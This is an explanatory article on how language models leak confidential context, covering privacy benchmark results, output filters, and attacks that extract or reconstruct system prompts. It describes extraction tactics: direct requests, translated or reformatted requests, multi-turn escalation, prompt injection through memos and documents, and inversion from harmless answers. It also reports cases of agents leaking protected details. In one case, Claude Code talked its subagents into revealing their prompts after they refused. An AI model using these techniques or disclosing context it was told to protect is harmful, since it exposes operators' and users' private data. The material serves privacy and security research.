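# How language models leak sensitive prompt content, and how far output filtering prevents it

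## Prompts, secrets and what counts as a leak

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, respond to the text they are given. In a finished product, much of that text does not come from the user. The company that runs the assistant (the operator) adds hidden instructions, a search system adds documents, and a memory feature adds notes from earlier conversations. Some of this text is private, and prompt leakage occurs when the model's output reveals any of it. The model may repeat the private text, reword it, or only write slightly differently because of it. Operators commonly defend against leakage by checking each answer before anyone sees it, and how well this works depends heavily on the form of the leak and on who is reading.

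### What the model reads before it answers

A language model works on tokens, which Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, describe as characters, words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. If c stands for everything the model reads beforehand, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer y, the probability of the whole answer is

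P(y | c) = P(y₁ | c) × P(y₂ | c, y₁) × P(y₃ | c, y₁, y₂) × …

The context c appears in every factor. A model doesn't keep the confidential parts of c separate from the rest, so a confidential note can affect the choice of every word, even in an answer about something else.

Everything in c is the context. For a deployed assistant it usually holds:

- the system prompt, meaning the operator's instructions, which come before the user's messages and which the user usually cannot see;
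- the conversation so far, with any files the user has uploaded;
- documents that a retrieval system has looked up, such as contracts, support tickets or patient records;
- memories from earlier sessions;
- the results of tools, for example a database query or a web search.

The amount of text a model can take in at once has grown quickly. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, put the limit at 8,192 tokens for the original GPT-4 and a million for its successor GPT-4.1, which is enough for several long books. *The Model's Tell* (2026) describes protected text and the user's questions as sharing one context window, so the model processes an untrusted user's question together with material that user should not see.

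A context secret is information in the context that some reader of the output should not learn. The model often has a good reason to have it. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish access from authorisation. An assistant may need a customer's occupation to route a support request, for example, without being authorised to send it to a marketing service. The example also shows that output includes more than the reply to the user. An agent, a model that acts by calling other software, writes the arguments for each call, and a secret in those arguments has left the context even if it doesn't appear in the reply.

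### Memorised text and copied text

A model can leak private text from two sources. One is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) defines memorisation as a model's tendency to store and reproduce specific training examples or rare sequences. Brown and colleagues describe an attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that recovered a person's full name, address and phone number. *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* (2024) cites findings that the same model could reproduce training passages of up to 1,000 words.

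A model can also leak a secret from its context, without ever having trained on it. A nurse can type a record in the morning, a retrieval system can add it to a prompt at noon, and the model can repeat it a second later. Remedies for memorisation (cleaning the training data, removing duplicates, training with privacy guarantees) therefore don't protect a record that arrives in the prompt. However, an operator can remove a record from the context and be certain that it no longer affects the next answer, whereas no one can remove a record from the weights as reliably.

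Privacy research has focused heavily on data stored in model weights. Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 48.4% dealt with leakage of training data, while only 2.0% dealt with leakage from the context of agents.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (HD Moore, 2026) showed that prompts also leak through logs, resellers and breached hosting companies. Output filters can't prevent these leaks, because they happen regardless of what the model answers. Between July and November 2026, a team led by Moore, chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). Every prompt contained unique web links and working credentials for empty accounts, so any use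 of them meant that a person or system had read the prompt. The team found that attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Prompts can also leak without a break-in. On a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest reseller, sellers could read and keep prompts by switching on request logs, as the news summary *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) explains. The routing service OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to outside hosts, dropped three of those hosts and withdrew its "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).

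### Three kinds of leak

In an invented example, managers at a company use an HR assistant whose context includes a note from the occupational health service: "Marta Lind has epilepsy and must not work nights." Marta's line manager uses the assistant to draw up rotas and plan team events. The manager is allowed to know that Marta can't work nights, but not that she has epilepsy.

A verbatim leak repeats the secret's own words or digits. For example, a user asks why Marta is missing from the late shift, and the assistant answers that Marta Lind has epilepsy. A program that searches answers for the note's words would find this leak.

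A paraphrase leak conveys the secret in other words, another language or another format. The assistant might write that Marta's seizures rule out late shifts, give the diagnosis in Polish, or spell it out with hyphens between the letters. The manager learns as much as before, but the word search may find nothing. Brown and colleagues point out that even rigidly formatted secrets can be paraphrased, since a writer can describe a social security number digit by digit in prose. They also show that implication makes it hard to define where a secret begins and ends. If a woman's divorce is private, a friend's question about custody of her children reveals it without mentioning divorce. An answer about Marta's "anticonvulsant prescription" also leaks by implication, and recognising the leak requires knowing what such drugs are for.

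A statistical leak is harder to see because the answer does not state the secret in any form, but the secret shifts the wording or numbers enough to allow an inference. Suppose the manager asks for team event ideas, and the assistant suggests something in the daytime in 30% of its answers with the health note in context and in 20% without it. One daytime suggestion is weak evidence for the diagnosis, since it multiplies the odds by 30/20, or 1.5. An evening suggestion multiplies them by 70/80, or 0.875. If someone asks a hundred times in fresh conversations and gets thirty daytime suggestions, the combined factor is 1.5³⁰ × 0.875⁷⁰, or about 17. A reader who initially gave the diagnosis a one-in-twenty chance would end up close to even odds, even though no checker could point to an improper sentence in any of the hundred answers.

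(The calculation assumes that the reader knows the two percentages. That turns out to be less of an obstacle than it sounds.)

Statistical leaks have been shown in experiments. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word did not appear in any of the stories. A second model, shown two stories and asked which one went with a given word, still chose correctly up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of those stories are closer to paraphrase: with "violin" as the secret, one model described a slender stringed instrument and its bow. There is no sharp boundary between paraphrase and statistical leaks, but a useful test is whether an attentive reader can learn the secret from a single answer or has to compare that answer with what the model would otherwise have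 written.

### When a disclosure is proper

The most widely used account in this field of what someone "should not learn" is contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a disclosure is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. The theory describes a flow of information by five parameters: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which it is shared, such as consent, confidentiality or legal duty). Changing any one of them can turn a proper disclosure into a violation.

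Marta's note illustrates this. The assistant is doing its job if it gives the sentence to the HR officer who arranges workplace adjustments, and Marta may read it herself. Giving the same sentence to her line manager, who is not allowed to see it, is a leak. If Marta then agrees that her manager should know, so that a colleague can help during a seizure, the recipient is the same but the transmission principle has changed, so the disclosure is proper.

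*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) works out a full set of access rules for an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 potential requesters, or 2,520 possible requests. The policy permits 259 of them. In 367 of the refusals, the requester had a suitable role, such as doctor, but no assigned relationship with the patient. The policy also denies clinical records to doctors acting in an administrative capacity. Because the clinic is synthetic, the proportions are not evidence about real clinics, but they illustrate how little a document's text determines who may see it. A filter that receives only the text of an answer therefore lacks most of the information it needs to judge whether the answer is a leak.

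Contextual integrity is also limited, as Thornton and colleagues stress, because it measures a flow of information against a norm but does not supply the norm. For example, the American health privacy law HIPAA may restrict who sees clinical records without specifying which nurse in a given clinic may open a particular patient's file, so someone with the authority to decide has to write that rule down.

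### Who is reading

The same answer can be safe to show one reader and dangerous to show another, even when neither is entitled to the secret. Most of the research involves one of four kinds of reader.

An ordinary recipient reads the answer in good faith and does not probe for secrets. Thornton and colleagues assume that all recipients are like this, and study accidental disclosure. Such readers mainly learn secrets through verbatim leaks and plain paraphrases, although a statistical trace is occasionally strong enough to notice. Holtzman and West give the example of a financial assistant told not to mention that its company is short of capital. Its report on another subject keeps using phrases like "running out of money".

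A curious user goes further and spends a few minutes asking the assistant pointed questions. This person has no special tools or plan, only a suspicion that the assistant has hidden instructions or knows something about a colleague.

In the threat model of *The Model's Tell*, an attacker with many queries knows the application and the type of protected text but not its content. The attacker sends crafted questions, observes the answers and adapts the next question to them. Security researchers call this black-box access. The questions need not look suspicious. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes an adversary who sends ordinary messages to an assistant and infers the secret from harmless replies. The adversary first queries the same public model with contexts of their own making to learn how a secret of this type shifts its answers. An outsider could estimate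 the 30% and 20% in the HR example this way. Only the model's provider, not the victim's operator, could observe the preparation.

The last reader also has the model's weights. This is realistic because many companies build on models that anyone can download. Such an attacker can practise attacks privately and without limit. If the rest of the context is known or easy to guess, the attacker can also compute the exact probability P(y | c) of an answer y for each candidate secret and see which secret makes the answer most likely. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* found that inference from innocent questions succeeded more often as the number of queries grew. Its highest success rates came in a grey-box setting, where the attacker has some access to the model beyond its text answers.

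### Checking answers, and scoring the check

In generate-then-filter, the model writes its answer with the secret in context, and a filter checks the answer before release. The filter may look for runs of words shared with the protected text, or may use another model to judge what the answer conveys. The system then releases the answer, redacts part of it, blocks it or replaces it.

The leak rate is the share of trials in which the output contains the secret, as the test defines it, and it depends on what counts as a trial. Dong and colleagues ran 120 sessions in which an untrusted memo claimed that a tool call required a customer's age, gender, income and occupation. Half the sessions leaked at least one of the four details, with rates for individual models ranging from 20.8% to 75.0%. Counted by detail, 195 of a possible 480 leaked, or 41%. Both overall rates are correct, but comparing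 them would be meaningless because they count different things. The definition of a leak also affects the rate. For the same answers, a test that counts only verbatim leaks will report a lower rate than one that also counts paraphrases.

The true-positive rate is the share of leaking answers that the filter catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it blocks. Thornton and colleagues call the corresponding errors privacy violations (forbidden disclosures that get through) and over-blocks (permitted disclosures that the system refuses). Either rate is easy to perfect alone. For example, a filter that blocks every answer catches every leak.

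A filter's error rates have to be read against how often answers leak. If 100 of 10,000 answers leak, a filter with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2% stops 95 leaks and misses 5. It also blocks 198 harmless answers, about two thirds of everything it blocks. An operator might accept that with ordinary recipients, but the filter is much less effective against a persistent attacker. If every attempt produces a leaking answer and the filter independently misses 5% of them, the probability that at least one gets through is 64% after twenty attempts and above 99% after a hundred.

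## How models copy private details in ordinary work

A model can leak private details without an attacker. If someone asks it to summarise a customer file, the summary may well include the account number, because copying details from the context is a large part of what makes models useful for such work.

### How a model copies

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every earlier token and combines their information in proportion to those weights. This is how a number on the first page of a document can affect a word the model writes forty pages later.

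Some attention heads work in pairs to continue a pattern. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), if the text contains A and then B, and A appears again, the pair raises the probability of B. Researchers call the second head an induction head.

Suppose a bank's assistant is summarising a complaint that begins "Priya Nair, account 4471 9026, disputes a charge." For simplicity, each word and each group of four digits counts as one token. The model has written "Priya Nair, account" and is about to generate the next token.

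1. As the model reads the complaint, a head in an earlier layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The internal representation of "4471" now includes the fact that "account" came just before.
2. The newest token in the summary is also "account". The induction head compares it with those marks, finds the match at "4471" and gives that position most of its weight.
3. The head passes on the identity of "4471", which raises that token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.
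4. The software picks "4471" and adds it to the summary. The newest token is now "4471", so the next match is at "9026", and the copying continues.

A modest increase in a token's logit can turn it from an unlikely output into a likely one. Adding k to the logit, with the others unchanged, multiplies the token's odds by e^k. If "4471" had a probability of 1 in 10,000 without the complaint in context, adding 12 to its logit would multiply its odds by about 163,000 and raise its probability to 94%.

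These four steps work the same way whether a bank clerk or a stranger will read the summary. Other parts of the model can counteract the copying, for instance after an instruction to leave out account numbers.

Matching on a single token is not enough to identify which detail to copy when that token precedes several different ones, as when the word "account" comes before forty different numbers in a file on forty customers. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem with words like "San" and "New", which can be followed by many different words within one text, and studies induction heads whose attention adapts to the context.

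The evidence is strongest in small models. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the weights of two-layer transformers with an induction head have a simple, readable structure. For a simplified task and a modified transformer, they proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and their experiments showed that three of those dimensions account for the head's appearance. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure* adds a causal test in working language models. When the researchers switched off all the induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted invented token sequences no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

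The induction-head account is partly an inference for the far larger models in commercial assistants. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in large models too, and in much more than word-for-word repetition. That fits how large models behave, but an account number in a summary doesn't show which heads copied it. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* points out that the framework covers only attention heads, not the MLP layers, a transformer's other main component. Induction heads explain verbatim leaks best, since a model that turns "epilepsy" into "seizures" is doing more than copying.

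### The first measurements

*Are Chatbots Ready for Privacy-Sensitive Applications?* (Priyanshu, Vijay et al., 2023) describes a test in which ChatGPT summarised cover letters from 100 invented candidates. The letters contained names, ages, addresses, social security numbers and visa details. According to the abstract, ChatGPT kept personal information verbatim in 57.4% of cases. The figure fell to 30.5% when the prompt asked for compliance with European data protection law, and to 15.2% when the prompt also listed what to remove.

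Each of these percentages is an average across six kinds of detail, not a share of cases, and the kinds were scored differently. Names, gender and visa status were scored yes or no. Addresses were given a BLEU score, which measures overlapping runs of words, and social security numbers a Jaro score, which measures how similar two strings are. By the standard Jaro formula, a number masked down to its last four digits still scores 0.70 against the original, and a completely masked one ("XXX-XX-XXXX") scores 0.45 because the hyphens match. Both formats were among ChatGPT's most common outputs. This may be why the social security score rose from 0.19 to 0.69 between two versions of the compliance instruction while the score for names fell from 0.64 to 0.06. The overall direction is believable, since full names disappeared entirely under the strictest instruction, but the averages are not comparable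 with later leak rates.

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models keep track of who should learn what. In the hardest part of its benchmark, ConfAIde, three people in a meeting discuss a secret about a fourth, such as a health problem or a surprise party. The fourth person then joins, and the model writes a summary for everyone who attended. GPT-4 included the secret in 39% of summaries and ChatGPT in 57%, even though the prompt told them to preserve privacy. The test counted only exact string matches, so it missed paraphrases. The rates apply only to this task, which used just 20 transcripts.

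ConfAIde also showed that a model can correctly judge a disclosure unacceptable and still make it. In 270 short scenarios, one character knows another's secret and has a reason to tell a third. Asked directly whether telling was acceptable, ChatGPT gave the wrong answer 4% of the time. When it wrote the character's reply ten times per scenario, it revealed the secret at least once in 93% of the scenarios. In its reasoning for about half of these failures, ChatGPT acknowledged the importance of privacy but revealed the secret anyway. In another 38%, it wrongly assumed that the listener already knew.

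### What current agents disclose

Newer tests give models more to read and more ways to send it on. In AgentCIScope (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents carry out 936 office tasks in working copies of applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulates 125 workplace cases in which an agent searches company data and then sends someone a message. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gives models a long list of remembered facts about an invented user and has them write messages on the user's behalf. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) uses the *CIMemories* profiles for conversations between two agents.

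All four benchmarks are based on contextual integrity, and none involves an outsider trying to extract anything. They differ in who receives the data and what counts as a leak.

| Benchmark | Who receives the data | What counts as a leak | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCIScope (Guo and colleagues) | Colleagues, clients and others whom the agent contacts | At least one protected detail reaches someone who should not have it | 32.5% and 94.4% of tasks |
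| CI-Work (Fu and colleagues) | A manager, a subordinate, a peer, another department or an outside party | The final message discloses at least one sensitive entry | 15.8% and 50.9% of cases |
| CIMemories (Mireshghallah and colleagues) | The addressee, such as a landlord or loan officer | A detail appears in any of five drafts of any message where it doesn't belong | 14.8% and 69.1% of details |
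| Loose Lips (Sharma and colleagues) | A second agent playing a role such as psychiatrist or landlord | The conversation states an inappropriate detail in full | About 1% and 5% of details |

The rates in the last column have different denominators. If 100 of a user's details are out of place in a conversation, a 4% rate in Loose Lips means that four of them leaked. AgentCIScope would count the whole conversation as one leak.

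In one AgentCIScope task, a recruiting coordinator asks an agent to email an engineering manager an update on job candidates. The coordinator wants the update to be complete and precise, and to use the wording of the source documents. Those documents include a note that one applicant had disclosed a misdemeanour from 2017. The manager is allowed to know how far each candidate has progressed, but not what the background check found. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra retrieved the note and included it in the email.

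All twelve combinations of model and agent software in this test completed more than 93% of the tasks. The lowest leak rate, 32.5%, came from Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, and the highest, 94.4%, from Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit. The agent software also affected the leak rate. Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw, another agent framework. Agents leaked details that look sensitive much less often than details that are sensitive only in context. On average, they leaked 17.1% of the protected credit card details and 29.4% of the social security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences.

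These rates come from deliberately hard cases. Guo and colleagues rewrote the instructions using ten patterns that tend to invite oversharing, such as a request for a self-contained briefing. They then ran each task with a separate agent and kept only those in which it leaked. A company therefore can't use the 32.5% to estimate how often its own assistant will leak in a normal week. Comparisons between agents are more informative, although the agent used to select the tasks ran on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the selected tasks may be unusually hard for related models.

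CI-Work, which did not select for leaks in this way, found that GPT-5 disclosed at least one sensitive entry in 27.8% of cases under ordinary instructions. Messages to superiors leaked more than messages to subordinates, and messages to outside parties generally leaked less than internal ones. A second model judged whether each entry had been disclosed. When Fu and colleagues compared its verdicts with human annotators' verdicts, 38 of the 43 disagreements were disclosures that the model had missed, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

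### Tool calls and reasoning traces

An agent can also leak private details through the arguments of a tool call. *ToolMinimize* (2026) calls it over-sharing when an agent fills these arguments with personal data the tool doesn't need. In its tests, 36% to 76% of calls still contained sensitive data after a prompt asked the agent to protect privacy.

The study of tool calls by Dong and colleagues shows how much the wording of a privacy rule in the prompt affects leaks. Their agents prepared a product offer, and any leaked details went to the service behind the tool. Most sessions included a misleading memo from an attacker, so the leak rates do not represent undisturbed work. With no visible privacy rule, 66.7% of sessions leaked. A general request to minimise data reduced this to 60.0%, a ban on the four specific fields to 46.7%, and a rule that expressly overrode any memo claiming otherwise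 to 26.7%. Under this last rule, two DeepSeek models stopped leaking, while three Claude models still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions.

That study searched for exact copies of the protected values and counted a session as safe if the model produced no arguments that the software could read, which lowered the leak rates of some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, with leaks in 5 of 24 sessions, but only 14 of its sessions contained readable arguments, and the rate among those was 36%.

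A monitor that reads only the model's prose would miss many of these leaks. Dong and colleagues searched the responses for language about making an exception to the policy, and found none in 26 sessions where the two DeepSeek models leaked. They also varied a customer's income while forbidding the model to use it, and found no sign that it influenced the recommended product tier, which stayed the same in all 60 calls.

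Reasoning traces can also leak private details. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before their final answer, and an application may display that text, log it or pass it to another agent. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green and colleagues, 2025), cited by Sharma and colleagues, found that reasoning models expose sensitive information in these steps even when the final answer appears controlled. For example, a model reasoning about whether to mention a diagnosis will often write the diagnosis in the trace. A filter that checks only the final answer does not prevent leaks through a visible trace.

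### What makes leaks more likely

When Fu and colleagues raised the number of sensitive entries in the context from one to twelve, with an equal number of essential entries, GPT-5 broke the rules in a growing share of cases but disclosed a smaller fraction of the sensitive entries. Longer entries increased both measures.

Mireshghallah and colleagues likewise found in CIMemories that violations rise as a user's stored memories accumulate. Their profiles average 147 personal details each, far more than most real ones. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, examined 766 real ChatGPT users with at least one stored memory and found 12,112 memories, or about 16 per person. All but a small fraction were mundane.

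Small chances of a leak also add up over many answers, as a filter's misses do. CIMemories shows this in GPT-5. After one task, the model had revealed 0.1% of the details it should have withheld in at least one context. After 40 tasks it had revealed 9.6%, and 25.1% when it wrote five drafts of each message. Given the same prompt, it leaked different details from one draft to the next.

In AgentCIScope, running each task five times instead of once raised the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points, which is less than independent chance would predict. If Opus 5 in Claude Code had a 32.5% chance of leaking in every run of every task, it would leak at least once in 86% of tasks over five runs, but it did so in only 46.0%. Its leaks cluster in particular tasks, so anyone testing an assistant can find most of the tasks where it leaks by running each one a few times.

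Pressure from the user also has a large effect. In CI-Work, GPT-5 leaked noticeably more when instructions asked for a thorough and concrete message, and its violation rate nearly doubled when they also pointed to specific sources. Some of that increase is debatable, because the agent may be sharing sensitive information on the user's explicit instruction. In one published example, the user tells the agent to mention that management has discussed putting the recipient on a performance plan.

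The evidence that reasoning makes models leak more is weak. Sharma and colleagues report higher leak rates when models reason before answering, but the differences are small, at 2.2% against 1.8% for one pair of models and 4.0% against 3.6% for another. In CI-Work, more reasoning effort slightly reduced GPT-5's leaks. In ConfAIde, GPT-4's leak rate was 39% without an instruction to reason step by step and 40% with it. These figures count only leaks in what the models sent, and a visible reasoning trace would add more.

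*Loose Lips* also reports in its abstract that leakage rises up to threefold between one and six turns of conversation. The threefold figure comes from one small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, whose rate rose from about 1.6% to 4.9%. A larger model from the same family showed no increase, and leakage per turn generally peaked in the first two turns.

Model size has no consistent effect across these tests. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more in CI-Work, perhaps because the smaller ones overlooked sensitive details in long documents. In CIMemories larger models did better, up to a point. Further training can also make matters worse without anyone intending it. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes models that, after training for helpfulness, bring up a stored memory of an inheritance dispute in a visa application. (Other kinds of training lower these rates.)

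### The trade against finishing the task

A leak rate is hard to interpret without a measure of whether the model did the work. CI-Work measures this with conveyance, the share of essential entries that reach the recipient. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate of the nine models, 15.8%, but delivered only 53% of the essential information. Grok-3 had the highest violation rate, 50.9%, and delivered 95%. Across models and recipients, conveyance and violations were moderately correlated (0.39).

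Sharma and colleagues go further and call the link between capability and leakage a structural feature of current agents. Their evidence comes from seven open-weight models in two families, and the other benchmarks contain clear exceptions. In CIMemories, GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B shared almost the same proportion of the necessary details, 56.6% and 57.6%, but GPT-5 revealed 25.1% of the inappropriate ones and Qwen 69.1%. In AgentCIScope, Opus 5 in Claude Code completed slightly more tasks than Grok 4.6 and leaked in about a third as many tasks. A given model under a given prompt does trade usefulness against privacy, but some models leak much less than others while being about as useful.

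Models struggle to separate necessary details from inappropriate ones partly because both often concern the same subject. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models usually pick the right domain for a message, such as finance for a loan application, but then fail to separate the financial details the loan officer needs from those the bank has no reason to see. A simple instruction to be careful can therefore suppress both. In CI-Work, a general instruction to withhold sensitive information cut GPT-5's violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but conveyance also dropped from 93% to 81%. In *Loose Lips*, instructing agents to consider the sender, the recipient and the task before sharing anything worked better, reducing leakage by about 61% on average with no average loss in completeness. But leakage rates were low to begin with, and several models hardly improved.

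### Would people agree with the labels?

All of these rates depend on what was judged inappropriate for the recipient to learn, and in the newer benchmarks a language model made most of those judgments. For CIMemories, GPT-5 labelled every combination of detail and task three times, playing someone very protective of privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. The benchmark keeps only the cases in which all three agreed. AgentCIScope uses a similar vote and then checks each label against a privacy law. This filtering makes the remaining labels easier to defend but removes the ambiguous cases, which an assistant in real use has to handle.

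Human checks mostly support the labels. In ConfAIde, five people compared two possible replies for each of the 270 scenarios, and a majority favoured disclosure in only nine. Three company employees reviewed a sample of CI-Work and agreed with its labels on 82.5% to 95.0% of entries, about as often as they agreed with one another (81.0% to 88.5%).

A human annotator who checked 50 sampled tasks from AgentCIScope agreed with 94.3% of the protected labels. Where the annotator disagreed, it was, for example, because an assistant could reasonably tell hotel staff about a guest's preferences so that they could personalise the service. Agents leaked personal preferences more often than any other category, so some of the leaks behind that 84.7% may be disclosures that many customers would welcome.

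Disputed labels can't explain most of the leaks, though. The tasks contain about three protected details each, so if 5.7% of the labels are wrong, at most about 17% of tasks contain a wrong one. Even the agent that leaked least did so in 32.5% of tasks. The labels are least reliable as a guide to what a particular workplace considers private. Fu and colleagues warn that privacy norms differ between organisations, countries and cultures, so a company that wants to know its leak rate has to test against its own rules.

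## Extracting hidden prompts by asking

In the office tests, agents disclosed private details that nobody was trying to extract. A user who does want hidden text can often get it by asking. The usual target is the system prompt. Rivals could use it to copy a product, and attackers could search it for refusal rules and tools.

### Why asking works

Chat software joins the system prompt and the user's message into one sequence of tokens. Special marker tokens show where each part begins, and the user can't edit them. However, the model processes the markers as more context, and nothing in the computation stops an attention head from copying a token from the system prompt. An operating system, by contrast, prevents a program from reading a file it has no permission to open.

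Developers train models to put the operator's instructions ahead of the user's and to keep the operator's instructions confidential. This makes a model less likely to repeat its prompt but doesn't rule it out. The effect of training can be seen by comparing chat models with base models, which have had no chat training. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) observed that base models tend to echo a hidden prompt word for word, while chat models paraphrase it.

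The simplest approach is to ask for the hidden prompt outright. An attacker can also ask for it in an altered form, such as a translation or an unusual layout, which the model's training may not have covered. Or they can spread the request over a conversation, asking in each turn for slightly more than the model has already disclosed. An attacker can also use prompt injection, which doesn't require talking to the model directly. They hide instructions in an email, web page or file that the model will read while working for someone else.

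### Early extraction rates

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested eleven models that had no defence. They wrote five requests for the hidden prompt and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into a hundred more. The hidden prompts were machine-written task instructions, opening messages from shared ChatGPT conversations, and role descriptions like the ones that operators write.

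An extraction counted as approximate if it contained at least 90% of the hidden text's tokens in the right order. By this measure, average success ranged from 68% for Alpaca-7B, a small early model, to 95% for the largest Llama 2 chat model. GPT-4 leaked 86% of its prompts approximately and 63% with every sentence intact, for less than a dollar per prompt. GPT-4 and the Llama 2 chat models leaked prompts even though they used markers to separate the system prompt from the user's text.

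Those models are now obsolete, but extraction also worked on later ones. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tried three styles of request on three collections of prompts. Without a defence, GPT-4 leaked 46% to 99% of the prompts, depending on the style of request and the collection, and the newer GPT-4.1 leaked 29% to 80%. Because rates vary this much for a single model, an extraction rate means little unless the requests and prompts used are also known.

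### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

A model asked for its instructions may make some up, and an attacker usually can't compare the answer with the original prompt. The attacker can check by asking in many different ways, because invented instructions tend to vary between attempts while the real prompt stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 16,000 extraction attempts to estimate how much of the true prompt one attempt contained, given what the other attempts had produced. When the estimate was above 90%, the extraction was genuine more than 90% of the time for every model they plotted except Alpaca-7B, for which the figure was 80%.

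Agreement between a model's answers is weaker evidence that they reveal its hidden prompt when the model has a habitual way of describing itself. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that chooses among 28 extraction strategies, and reported 100% success on 41 commercial models. They counted an extraction as successful if the model gave sufficiently similar answers to repeated and varied requests. By their own grading, only 2% of the extractions were verbatim and 29% contained detailed rules. The other 68% gave a basic identity and generic guidelines, which a model could produce from its training without any hidden prompt. Consistent answers can also be false. Eleven of the models named the wrong developer, and six of those never gave the right one.

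The method did better where the researchers could check it. They measured cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts' meanings and gives identical texts a score of 1. The prompt recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 against the version its developer, xAI, had published. In trials with known prompts, attempts that agreed more with each other tended to be closer to the original, a strong correlation of 0.94. Four leading models from late 2025 scored between 0.60 and 0.79 without a defence. These scores measure similarity in meaning, so 0.79 doesn't mean that 79% of the prompt leaked.

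In the same study, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code printed its 6,973-token instructions when asked directly. Its subagents, helper models with their own prompts, refused at first, but Claude Code persuaded them to disclose theirs. Others had already extracted one subagent's prompt from the published software package, and the version recovered in the study scored 0.94 against that text.

### Rebuilding a prompt from ordinary answers

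All of these methods need at least one answer that repeats or describes the prompt. Language model inversion, which doesn't need such an answer, trains a second model, the inverter, on outputs whose prompts are known and then uses it to guess the prompt behind new outputs.

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs prompts from the model's next-token probabilities instead of its text. Llama 2 computes 32,000 of these probabilities at each step, and they contain information about much earlier tokens. When the researchers replaced one word in a Wikipedia passage with a synonym, small differences in the probabilities persisted well beyond that word. A model trained on about two million prompts to reconstruct them from these probabilities exactly recovered 27% of unseen prompts from the same collection, and between 6% and 11% of prompts from two other collections.

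Nazir and colleagues improved on this by using the probabilities from many successive tokens. They recovered 51% of prompts exactly from the chat version of Llama 2, compared with 23% for the earlier method, but found system prompts much harder to recover than user prompts. Their attack needs token probabilities, which many services don't display. If a service lets customers raise a chosen token's logit, an attacker can work out the probabilities by finding how large an increase makes that token the most likely. A provider can prevent this by removing the setting.

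In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) recovered system prompts with output2prompt, a method that needs only the model's text outputs.

1. They asked the assistant four ordinary questions: to describe itself, suggest questions for users to ask, list situations where it would be useful, and compare itself with ChatGPT. Each answer had 16 short items, which gave 64 pieces of text.
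2. They trained an inverter on 25,000 invented system prompts and the 64 pieces of text that each one produced. GPT-3.5 had written the prompts from the names and descriptions of real apps in OpenAI's GPT Store.
3. They gave the inverter the 64 pieces of text from an assistant with an unknown prompt, and it wrote a reconstruction.

On 29 real GPT Store prompts, the reconstructions shared little wording with the originals, with a BLEU score of 6.4 out of 100. However, GPT-4o compared the prompts without running them and judged that 19 of the 29 reconstructions would probably produce similar outputs to the originals. The average cosine similarity was 0.90, but Morris and colleagues found that even guesses with almost no wording in common with the original scored about 0.75 with the same similarity model.

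None of the 64 pieces of text has to look like a leak. For example, the operator would be happy for anyone to read that the HR assistant can plan rotas. The inverter recovers the prompt only by combining many such answers, so a filter that checks one answer at a time may find nothing to block. Screening the questions for attacks doesn't help either, because they are harmless too.

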